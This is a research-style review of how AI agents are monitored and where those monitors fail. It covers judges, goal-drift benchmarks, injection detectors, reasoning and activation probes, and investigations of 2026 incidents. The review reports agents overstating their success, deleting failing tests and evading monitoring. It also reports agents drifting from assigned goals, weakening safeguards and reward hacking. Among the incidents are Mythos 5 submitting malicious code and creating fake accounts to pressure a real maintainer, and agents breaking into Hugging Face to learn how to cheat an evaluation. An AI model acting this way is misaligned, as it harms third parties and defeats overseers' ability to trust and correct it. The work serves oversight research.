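The judge works in two stages. On 10,000 real tool calls, a quick filter blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a slower review of the blocked actions reduced that to 0.4 percent. The review also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped. The full system missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as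 having consented to it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the judge switched on. But only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so there were very few successful attacks for the judge to prevent. The benefit of a reviewing step is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with OpenAI's automatic review.

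### Measuring drift from an assigned goal

In a simulation, researchers can measure departures from the task without a judge. Before running their trading simulation, Arike and colleagues labeled each stock as fitting either the assigned goal or the rival one. They compared each run with a baseline run in which the same model faced no pressure to change its goal.

Their first score covers what the agent does. Let $\phi$ be the share of the available money that it invests in stocks that fit the assigned goal. With $b$ for the baseline run and $e$ for the run under test,

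$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e) .$$

If the baseline agent puts 80 percent of its money into the right stocks and the tested agent puts in 60 percent, the score is 0.2.

The second score covers what the agent fails to do. It applies when the agent has first pursued the rival goal on instructions and should then sell the stocks it bought for that purpose. Let $\psi$ be the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks:

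$$GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\; \psi_e - \psi_b) .$$

When the assignment was plainly worded and messages argued for the rival goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for actions if the assigned goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was cutting emissions. A stricter prompt, which described the assigned goal as the agent's one and only goal, reduced drift in every case.

Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs that required it to switch back to its assigned goal. But in the hardest version, after 64 steps of pursuing profit and with further pressure to continue, its inaction score was 0.72. It bought the right stocks but kept most of the wrong ones. A monitor that checks each proposed action against the task could approve every purchase in such a run and miss the drift, because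 there is no proposed action to check when the agent fails to sell.

When Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier steps with meaningless filler of the same length, the models drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause of the drift. The models seemed to be copying the pattern of their earlier behavior, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

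Menon and colleagues found the same split in newer models. After a 32-step period under another goal, several put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. Part of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently only once the prompt made explicit that the budget included stocks it already held. A high drift score can therefore result from an ambiguous assignment rather than a change in the agent's objective.

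They also rewrote the assigned goal partway through some runs. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. A monitor that looks for changes in behavior would have missed this departure from the assignment, because the agents' behavior didn't change.

Menon and colleagues added a hospital simulation in which the agent must put insured patients first, while messages and deaths in the queue push it to treat the sickest first. Drift is the share of pairs of patients in the wrong order, so a queue of four patients, which has six pairs, scores 0.33 if two pairs are wrong. An agent that puts the sickest patients first gets a high drift score because the score measures fidelity to the assignment, regardless of the assignment's merit. The amount of drift agents inherited from an earlier agent's record differed greatly between trading stocks and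 ordering patients.

### Judging a run before it is finished

A monitor is most useful before harm occurs, but that is also when it has the least evidence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors at this stage with 1,000 short runs in pairs. In each pair, an agent does the same task once with a hidden unethical aim and once without. In one task, a university department publishes admission criteria, adjusts the weights in its scoring rubric and discusses how applicants fit with faculty. Each step is defensible, but together they can be preparation for favoring chosen candidates. The benchmark cuts off each run that has a hidden aim before its first openly unethical step, and the monitor has to predict how the run ends.

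The main measure is the F1 score. Half of the runs are bad, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.667. Human annotators scored 0.907, after the researchers excluded those who did very badly. The open model Gemma 3 27B scored 0.839 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.815. GPT-4o scored 0.613, which is worse than flagging everything, and three models built to detect unsafe content scored below 0.3. Scores rose as the monitors saw more of the run.

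Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of most of the Qwen models tested, in one case from 0.796 to 0.588. In the runs they missed, the models tended to judge each step by itself or to trust anything that followed a formal procedure. Monitors that compare one action at a time with the task may miss similar runs.

*PreAct-Bench* also estimates how models would perform if only 8 percent of runs were bad, a rate borrowed from malicious user requests. Gemma would miss 14 percent of the bad runs, and about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. GPT-5.4 would raise no false alarms but would miss 31 percent of the bad runs. None of the models the paper highlights met its fairly lenient standard of missing at most a quarter of bad runs, with at least 70 percent of alarms correct.

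The benchmark only partly tests for hijacking. A language model wrote its runs, which have five to ten steps, and the hidden aim is present from the start rather than appearing midway. *PASTABench* (2026), with 1,139 runs, also covers when a monitor should step in. In its example, a warning marks some files as critical, and the agent later orders their deletion without asking for confirmation. The monitor has to halt the agent before the deletion, but halting it too early disrupts normal work.

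### Long runs and false alarms

Showing a monitor more of an agent's record does not always help. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used seven Claude models to monitor an agent that reads a user's emails and pays what she owes her friends. In the bad runs, the agent might pay the wrong person or take money from a budget the user had ruled out. The researchers lengthened the records with unrelated emails and file searches, and had each model rate how suspicious each run was from 1 to 5.

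The study compared the monitors' average suspicion ratings for bad and harmless runs. Beyond about 30,000 tokens, the monitors could rate harmless runs as more suspicious than bad ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the two averages had almost vanished by 50,000 tokens. Moving the alarm threshold can't fix this, because the scores no longer separate the two groups.

It helped to have one model extract the relevant facts from the full record and a second judge only that summary. For Sonnet 4.5, this kept the difference above 1.5 points for most types of violation, even in the longest records. But the comparison favors the two-step method, because its first model had instructions tailored to each type of violation, while the ordinary monitor received a general prompt. The ordinary monitor was also instructed that a lack of explicit authorization was not suspicious, which is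 odd in a test of whether payments match the user's wishes.

People also get worse over long sessions. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject an agent's commands and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and their rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic's judge blocked 89 percent of the same commands and did no worse in longer sessions. It may have avoided the problem Yang and colleagues found because it reads a much shorter record, without tool outputs or the agent's explanations. The commands were also plainly destructive, which made them easier to recognize than a payment to the wrong friend.

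## Telling an authorized change of goal from an unauthorized one

A monitor that checks an agent's actions against its task needs an up-to-date record of that task, because the task can change for good reasons. A user may correct a request, an operator may move a set-point, or the agent may learn something that makes its plan useless. The ActGuard paper found that even agents that were not under attack seldom kept to their initial plans.

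*AgentTracer* (2026) describes a monitor that compares each step from a decision to an action with what the user intended. In 100 runs without an injection, it checked 394 steps and labeled 38 of them misaligned. Manual review found that 13 of those labels were wrong (3.5 percent of the legitimate steps) and 25 were correct, because the agents had departed from their tasks with no attacker involved. To an operator looking only for hijackings, all 38 would be false alarms. The monitor attributes a misaligned step to an injection only if it can also trace a path from outside material to the action, which should screen out some of these false alarms.

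An agent can also exceed its authority on its own initiative. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) describes agents on computing clusters responding to a permission error or a missing package by weakening a safeguard without authorization.

### The Oldsmar water plant

On February 5, 2021, the set-point for sodium hydroxide at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Sodium hydroxide, or lye, controls the water's acidity and causes burns at high concentrations. An operator immediately restored the setting, and the water supplied to the plant's 15,000 customers was unaffected.

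Three days after the intrusion, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office described two remote logins by an unknown suspect in *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021). The first, at 8:00 a.m., caused no concern because supervisors regularly checked the plant remotely. During the second, at 1:30 p.m., the operator saw the remote user raise the lye setting. The sheriff inferred a motive from this act, calling it clearly the work of someone trying to harm others (KPBS, 2021).

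WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, offered another explanation the next day. In *Considerations Regarding Oldsmar, Florida Water Treatment Plant Compromise* (2021), it asked whether someone with authorized access had meant to enter 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. Replacing the 1 in 100 with 111 gives 11,100, which matches the value entered.

Al Braithwaite, who was Oldsmar's city manager during the incident, said in March 2023 that there had been no attack. He said FBI officials thought the employee praised for catching the change had probably caused it by accident. According to the Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023), the FBI itself said only that it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The sheriff's office said its case was still open. One paragraph of the joint federal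 advisory, CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, now begins with unidentified actors gaining unauthorized access and ends with the FBI's failure to confirm an intrusion.

An employee's mistake now seems the more likely explanation, because a federal investigation did not confirm an intrusion and the number is consistent with a typing error. But Braithwaite's account is secondhand and hard to reconcile with the sheriff's report that the operator watched a remote user make the change. In December 2022, Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* still treated the incident as an attack.

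The only disagreement is about who moved the set-point and why. Idaho National Laboratory lists 23 signs that staff could have noticed and rates nearly all of them easy to perceive. However, some of the main ones, such as a remote login and a moving cursor, would also have appeared whenever a supervisor checked the plant from home. The laboratory concedes that the logins would not have prompted a security response, since the accounts were valid and remote access was routine. The plant's computers also shared a single password for remote access, according to a Massachusetts *Notice to Public Water Suppliers*. Even with a complete list of logins, staff could therefore have told only that someone knew the password, not who it was.

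### What a computing cluster's logs contain

The agent that reads project B's files while debugging a job in project A raises the same difficulty, but there is no dangerous number to attract attention. Li calls it a *hijacked authorized agent* because it leaves its task without exceeding its permissions. Li compares the information available from a cluster's existing controls with what an investigator would need, roughly as follows.

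| Source of information | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Login system | Which user the account belongs to | Whether an action came from that user's request or from injected text |
| Scheduler accounting | How much computing the account used | Whether the user asked for it |
| File and network audits | Which data moved over the monitored channels | Whether data left through an approved channel, such as a request to an AI model |
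| Agent's action log | What the agent did | Whether it was following the task or the attacker |

Li argues that investigators cannot reconstruct the task from these logs after an incident unless the agent's software recorded the task and linked it to the actions that followed.

Li plans a benchmark, TaskBound, to measure the problem. Each scenario will pair a user's task with an explicit policy of what the task allows, and a fixed program will check for violations. The scenarios will cover job submission, access to projects' files, and silent changes to scientific parameters. The benchmark is meant to test whether agents finish the assigned work, whether planted text redirects them, and whether a defense makes them safer without making them useless. When Li described TaskBound in July 2026, it was still under development and had no detection results.

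The nearest measurements come from coding agents. In *AgentSpy* (2026), an agent runs a script that someone has tampered with. The agent's own log contains only the command that runs the script, whereas a monitor in the operating system can record the files the script touched, the programs it started and the computers it contacted. Agents carried out the planted behavior in 18 of 50 runs. The system-level monitor detected 14 of these and raised no alarms in the other 32, although with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 9 percent. Recording more of an agent's effects therefore helps detect planted behavior. But none of the 32 runs included a user who wanted the same thing done, so the results don't show whether the monitor can distinguish authorized behavior from unauthorized behavior.

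### Aligned and misaligned instructions

Many prompt injection detectors look for instructions in material that should contain only data. They also flag harmless text, because tools often return advice, such as a grammar checker telling a writing assistant to use the active voice. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts inputs into three classes: those with instructions that try to override the intended task (misaligned), those with instructions consistent with it (aligned), and those with no relevant instructions.

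Their classifier is not a behavior-only monitor. It reads the model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly each token draws on every other token. For token $i$ of the input $x$ and token $j$ of the higher-ranking instruction $s$, such as the user's request, let $z_{i,j}$ list the attention values across all the model's layers. The simpler of two versions averages these lists,

$$\bar{z} = \frac{1}{|x|\,|s|} \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{|s|} z_{i,j} ,$$

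and a small network assigns the result to a class. Misaligned text tends to pay less attention to the user's request. The other version processes each list before averaging, which preserves more detail.

On the group's own benchmark, which GPT-4o generated, both versions wrongly flagged at most 3 percent of harmless tool outputs and missed at most 5 percent of misaligned ones, averaged over eight fields of work. This held for all three open models used to supply the attention values. Prompt-Guard 2, a detector from Meta, missed at least 70 percent of misaligned outputs in every field.

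Errors were more common on IHEval, an older benchmark from another group. In tests of user messages against the system's standing rules, the simpler version missed 10 to 16 percent of misaligned inputs and wrongly flagged 2 to 8 percent of aligned ones. The more detailed version did better, missing 4 percent and wrongly flagging 3 percent for the model Qwen3-8B. Both versions made at most a handful of errors on tool outputs.

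These error rates are low, but an instruction can be aligned with a task without being authorized. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, and an email in the inbox gives new bank details. The email is consistent with the task whether the supplier or a thief sent it, so it counts as aligned by Jia and colleagues' definition. If the user instead corrects the request in an email that the agent reads with a tool, the correction counts as misaligned because it would override the task. The classifier also has to be given the ranking of sources. It can compare a tool's output with the user's request only because the surrounding software has already identified the user's text.

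### Judging by context and consequences

One view is that a monitor seldom needs to know who gave an order, because the task and the order's likely effects usually show whether it makes sense. There is good evidence that the task matters. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained five detectors on one collection of runs and tested them on another. All five did no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that asks a language model whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set, reached 0.93 without training on either collection. However, Meta had evaluated its prompt on the second collection, so that score may be inflated.

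At Oldsmar, judging the change by its consequences was enough to protect the water. No legitimate purpose called for 11,100 parts per million, so the operator could correct the setting without knowing who had entered it. If the operator had missed it, the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the drinking supply, and the system also had acidity alarms. CISA also recommends physical limits, such as a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, which work against both intruders and employees' mistakes.

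The city could not tell from the consequences whether it needed to shut out an intruder or prevent keyboard errors. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* recounts how federal officials cited the incident, which may have been a mistake, when arguing for cybersecurity grants and new rules for water utilities.

A smaller change would have been harder to judge. The groundwater at Oldsmar varies, so the controls allow a wide range of lye settings. If an intruder had moved the setting from 100 to 111, the change would have looked like an ordinary adjustment, like turning the thermostat up to 25 degrees. Reading project B's files also looks ordinary, and any harm would come later, when the data go somewhere they shouldn't.

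### Keeping a record of who gave the order

On the rival view, authority depends on who issued an order, and the order's content cannot establish it. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) includes this difficulty in its dataset of 12,536 artificial runs, 1,500 of which contain legitimate material that resembles an attack. *DriftNet* (2026) gives two examples, an email with a security warning that the agent is supposed to handle and an audit address inside the user's own organization. Attack text and legitimate text appear in the same data field, with nothing to mark their origin. The language model that Pinjari and Saint-Germain used to screen their labels misjudged the legitimate material that resembled attacks.

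Agents have the same trouble when a message only claims authority. In one test in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), the agent was allowed to send an email only when appropriate, for instance if the user had authorized it. When the user had restricted what it could do, an agent running Llama 3.3 70B still sent the email 54 percent of the time if the incoming request claimed authority, and 50 percent of the time if it did not. A version of the model trained to resist prompt injection sent the email more often, 88 and 85 percent of the time respectively. Its training may have taught it to spot the typical wording of an injection rather than to check who was entitled to give the order.

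A trusted record would supply the missing fact from outside the text. Li recommends that the agent's software label the origin of every user instruction, file, tool output and message from another agent. *ASCEND* (2026) proposes a validator for computing clusters that accepts an action only if the project and operation are authorized, the resources fit the site's rules, and total use stays within an approved budget. The existing prototype does not fully enforce this, because the agent uses the account of the researcher who owns the policy files, and it can still reach the scheduler directly. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) also criticizes current checks on submitted jobs, because they depend on the security of the machine that runs them and stop once the scheduler accepts the job. A record that a hijacked agent can alter has the same weakness as the speed readings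 at Natanz.

For the thermostat, a protected record would show whether the owner or someone else ordered 25 degrees. At Oldsmar, individual accounts and a reliable log could have spared investigators years of argument, but they would not have made the setting safe. If an employee mistyped the number, a monitor that checked only for authority would have accepted 11,100, because the employee was authorized to adjust the lye.

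The cluster is the hardest case for this answer. The record would show that the researcher never mentioned project B, but the same would be true of most other files the agent opens, because nobody lists them in advance when asking why a job failed. Suppose the log truthfully reports that the job stopped because it was missing a file kept in project B. Opening that file is sensible replanning, but the idea came from the same untrusted log as a planted instruction would, so a label of origin can't distinguish the two. The monitor would need to know how far the researcher had delegated, and Li leaves open how users should specify that when scientific work is exploratory. Delegation to an outside source also explains all of MELON's false alarms.

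A record of instructions is necessary when a stranger and a principal could plausibly give the same order, but someone still has to interpret the record. Context shows whether an action falls within a loosely worded request, and the action's consequences show how much a wrong interpretation would matter.

### What false alarms cost

Legitimate look-alikes make alarms less trustworthy even when a detector's overall score is good. Abbasi and colleagues trained one detector on the tools agents called and features such as the length of a run, and it had an AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless runs but 39 percent of the look-alikes.

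Suppose that 2 percent of sessions are hijacked and that 27 percent of the harmless ones are look-alikes, as in the test data. In 1,000 sessions, the detector would catch about 15 of the 20 hijackings and raise about 188 false alarms, or about 12 for every hijacking caught. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 34 hours. If no harmless session were a look-alike, 11.7 percent of alarms would be real, compared with 3.9 percent if all of them were. An organization whose users often change their minds could therefore get much worse results than a published test suggests, even with the same detector and the same number of attacks.

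Even when a detector knows the user's request, most of its alarms can be false. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, AlignmentCheck flagged 17 percent of harmless runs on the collection where it scored 0.93. At the same attack rate, fewer than 1 in 10 of its alarms would be real. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, about 1 in 3 would be real on that collection, but only 1 in 19 on the artificial runs with look-alikes. For half of the first detector's alarms to be real, a record of instructions or some other check would have to dismiss 92 percent of the false alarms without dismissing any hijacking.

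When a defense blocks actions instead of alerting an analyst, a mistaken block can keep the agent from finishing a task the user authorized. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) measured how often agents completed authorized tasks under several defenses. In its "energy" category, completion fell from 93 percent to 68 percent with a defensive prompt and to 69 percent with LlamaFirewall, which includes AlignmentCheck. With a third defense, ResGate, completion was 95 percent in that category but fell from 99 to 90 percent in another.

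## What a monitor gains from an agent's reasoning and internal states

A hijacked agent and an obedient one may take the same action with equally plausible instructions on record, and differ only internally. The company that runs the model can read the private reasoning the model writes before it acts and record its activations as it produces each word. Both sources have exposed misconduct that final reports did not reveal or that other monitors missed. However, most of the studies looked for agents that were failing or cheating, rather than agents that an outsider had redirected.

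### What written reasoning adds

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organization Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2 percent contained severe cases of agents overstating their success, and about 2 percent contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring. In one session, an agent assigned to update a set of software tests listed them as converted in its final report. In its reasoning just before the report, however, the agent had noted that one test was failing and that it had removed that test.

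A user who read only the report would have believed it, but a monitor that read the reasoning would have found the admission in a single sentence. A monitor that saw only behavior could have found the missing test by comparing the files before and after, but it would have had to decide whether the deletion was part of the job. Reading the reasoning saves the monitor most of that work, if the reasoning is available and the monitor can understand it.

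*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) identifies two main ways this condition can fail. The model may not put its reasoning into words, or it may write it in a form that others can't interpret. The reasoning only has to reveal what the model used it to think about, not give a complete and accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to score reasoning on two measures. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether it contains everything a person would need to arrive at the same output. If the agent in the cluster example went from reading project A's log to opening project B's files without giving a reason, its reasoning would be legible but have poor coverage. Several leading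 models of 2025 scored high on both. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a measure of how models reason by default, so tests against models that try to mislead a monitor are still needed.

### When training changes the reasoning

In a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations called the ability to monitor reasoning a "fragile" opportunity. A year later, Google measured one way of damaging that ability and published the result in the safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

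Google analyzed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, terms associated with taking shortcuts to a good score were 61 percent less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts were 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

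A monitor that catches exactly the shortcuts the reasoning mentions would have caught 89 percent of all shortcuts at the start of the run and 64 percent at the end. If the 26 percent increase roughly matches the growth in the number of shortcuts, the monitor would have raised about a tenth fewer alarms at the end, even though the model took about a quarter more shortcuts. An operator judging the model by those alarms would have concluded that its behavior was improving.

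In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the affected run. The figures show that training on the reasoning can make it less useful as evidence, but not how much reasoning today's products leave out, because Google did not use the affected run for any production model. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had unusually strong control over what it wrote in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for measuring such control did not yet exist.

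Google also needed evidence other than an admission to count a silent shortcut. A monitor that checked the solutions had a chance of noticing the increase that was not visible in the reasoning.

### Reading the activations

An *activation probe* is a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside the model. After each word, a given layer of the network holds a long list of numbers, $h$. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

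$$s = w \cdot h + b .$$

A high score $s$ raises an alarm. The probe adds little computation, because the model has already calculated $h$ to produce its next word.

In 2026, *Goal-Drift Probes* tested whether probes could predict that an agent was about to lose track of its task. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and did chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. Three steps before a failure, the probe's AUROC was 0.989, far above both a baseline that used the agent's behavior and controls that used random combinations of the activations or shuffled labels. The table shows how robust the result was.

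| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original test, three steps ahead | 0.989 |
| After removing information about the step number | At least 0.939 at every layer |
| Types of task left out of training | 0.99 on average |
| Two new collections of runs | 0.88–0.91 |
| A separate set of about 970 runs | 0.88–0.90 |
| The same method on a Llama-3-8B agent | 0.97–0.98 |

If failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones, a probe could score well just by tracking how far the run had gone. To guard against this, the researchers subtracted everything in the activations that varied linearly with the step number, and most of the signal remained.

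The decline in AUROC on new collections can mean a much larger decline in the share of bad runs caught. If the scores of good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1 percent of good runs, a monitor catches about 82 percent of bad runs at an AUROC of 0.989 and about 28 percent at 0.89.

A larger difficulty is that the probe predicts failure. When the researchers compared the directions $w$ for different kinds of failure, the cosine of the angle between any two was at least 0.79. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0. The researchers conclude that the model has a single internal signal for being about to fail, whatever the cause. A competent hijacked agent isn't about to fail, so there is no particular reason to expect that signal in its activations.

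In the same study, probes could also identify which task the agent was working on, with a balanced accuracy of 83.4 percent (the average of the accuracies for each task). So the activations contain information about the agent's current objective as well as about how well it is doing. But each agent had one assigned task, and nobody replaced it partway through.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) looks for agents that earn a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, for example by finding the answer key. Reward hacking resembles a changed objective more than failure does, because the agent may work skillfully throughout and pass every test.

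Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, started from simple artificial coding examples. It averaged the activations on examples with reward hacking, averaged those on examples without it, and took the difference as the direction to look for:

$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{hacking}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}} .$$

To check what this direction represents, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for passages that activate it strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers that are fast only when someone runs a speed test. This is reassuring because a direction that only tracked some quirk of the coding examples would be unlikely to activate strongly on that passage.

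Goodfire's probes based on this signal caught reward hacking that language models reading the agents' reasoning had missed, and they also worked well on data unlike their training data. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of runs by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max), depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples of reward hacking include models recognizing that they are in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying solutions from memory. The high rates may partly reflect a broad definition, because an agent can notice that it is in a test and still do the work honestly.

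A probe that detects deception does not necessarily detect a hijacked goal. An agent that follows a false instruction to forward an invoice to a thief may show no internal sign of cheating, because it may be treating the instruction as its principal's. The probe could detect an intention to deceive, if the agent has one, but not whether the person who gave the instruction had the authority to do so.

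### Combining the sources

OpenAI monitors its own agents using both their reasoning and their internal activations. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding to the findings. According to SecurityWeek, classifiers check the model's activations at every token it produces. Automated investigators then read the agent's reasoning and tool use in suspicious cases, looking for signs of data theft, unauthorized access, destructive acts or attempts to bypass safeguards.

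The later layers are necessary because even a classifier that misfires on one token in a million would flag about 10 percent of normal 100,000-token runs. A slower reviewer can dismiss most of those alarms, as the second stage of Claude Code's judge does, but it reviews only what the first layer flags.

High-priority alerts go directly to OpenAI's security and research staff, who must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A convincing but unverified explanation therefore isn't enough to keep the agent running. The rule also means that a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work if staff can't rule it out in time.

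OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat it. Recorded incidents are realistic tests, but the designers already know what went wrong in them. Audits of current traffic can reveal problems nobody has thought to simulate.

Anthropic searched its records in a different order, starting with outward signs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security evaluations. The company first scanned about 481 million transcripts for indications of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent) that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

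An earlier search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found only three of the four. It missed the fourth because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. Better access to the agent's reasoning would not have helped, because nobody had examined those runs.

### What investigators needed in July 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 show how much harder it is to establish why agents did something than what they did. One occurred during an evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately gave them real internet access. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the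 code.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the first clue came from outside the agent, when the Institute's security team noticed data leaving a testing system on July 28. Staff then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge and found 10 in which an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. They counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

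Actions and their effects were therefore enough to discover the incident, but not to explain it. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it believed that, the attack might have been an honest mistake about the limits of the assignment.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for the Institute by changing what the agent knew. On a long task, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the evaluation or that the internet was real. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the results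 of its actions. Separately, they asked the agent whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet it carried on attacking, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Mythos 5 responded much more to a direct prohibition than to evidence that it would hurt someone. This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because the same evidence did change its answers.

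The errors in Mythos 5's justifications favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human maintainer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the file is no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported that conclusion. Careless reasoning would probably have produced some errors in both directions.

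Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because it wrongly concludes that the agent's approach is acceptable. Their evidence supports that interpretation, but it comes from replays that really were simulated. A model that suspected this could attack in the replay and still refrain in real life, so they left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study. Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models, which they think may be partly because it more often recognized that it might be in an alignment test.

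The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

A monitor that flagged only explicit reasoning about harm would have missed many of the attacks. Such reasoning appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of the replays with an attack, depending on the model, and it often came with a claim that the target or the environment was simulated. These claims can mislead even a monitor that reads everything. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic concluded from an earlier incident that its own monitor, which reviews runs afterward, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions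 seem justified. Claude Code's judge is less exposed to such reasoning because it never sees the agent's explanations.

In the other incident, agents at OpenAI coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. According to Goodfire, the break-in was reconnaissance to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation, not an attempt to get money or intellectual property. Someone who saw only the intrusion would have had little reason to guess this, since a thief might also begin with reconnaissance.

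An independent account required unusual access. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR, which evaluates AI models, says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what its account notes. In AISI's work, only a small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could analyze unredacted transcripts, while a larger group used redacted ones.

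Neither incident fits the definition of a hijacking, because the agents went beyond their assignments without an outsider redirecting them. However, an investigator who saw only their actions would have had to know everything the agents had read to rule out an outsider. At AISI, even the model's complete reasoning did not establish its motive until investigators ran the model again and saw which facts changed its behavior.

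### When only behavior is available

The maintainer in the AISI incident could not read Mythos 5's reasoning, and Hugging Face could not read the reasoning of OpenAI's agents. People affected by an agent's work will usually be unable to read its reasoning, and they may not even know which model they are dealing with.

People can still protect themselves from malicious code without knowing the motive behind it. A reviewer can reject a proposed change to a program because of what the code does, whether its author is a criminal, a hijacked agent or an agent that believes it is in a simulation. In this case, the malicious code never entered the maintainer's project, and the Institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

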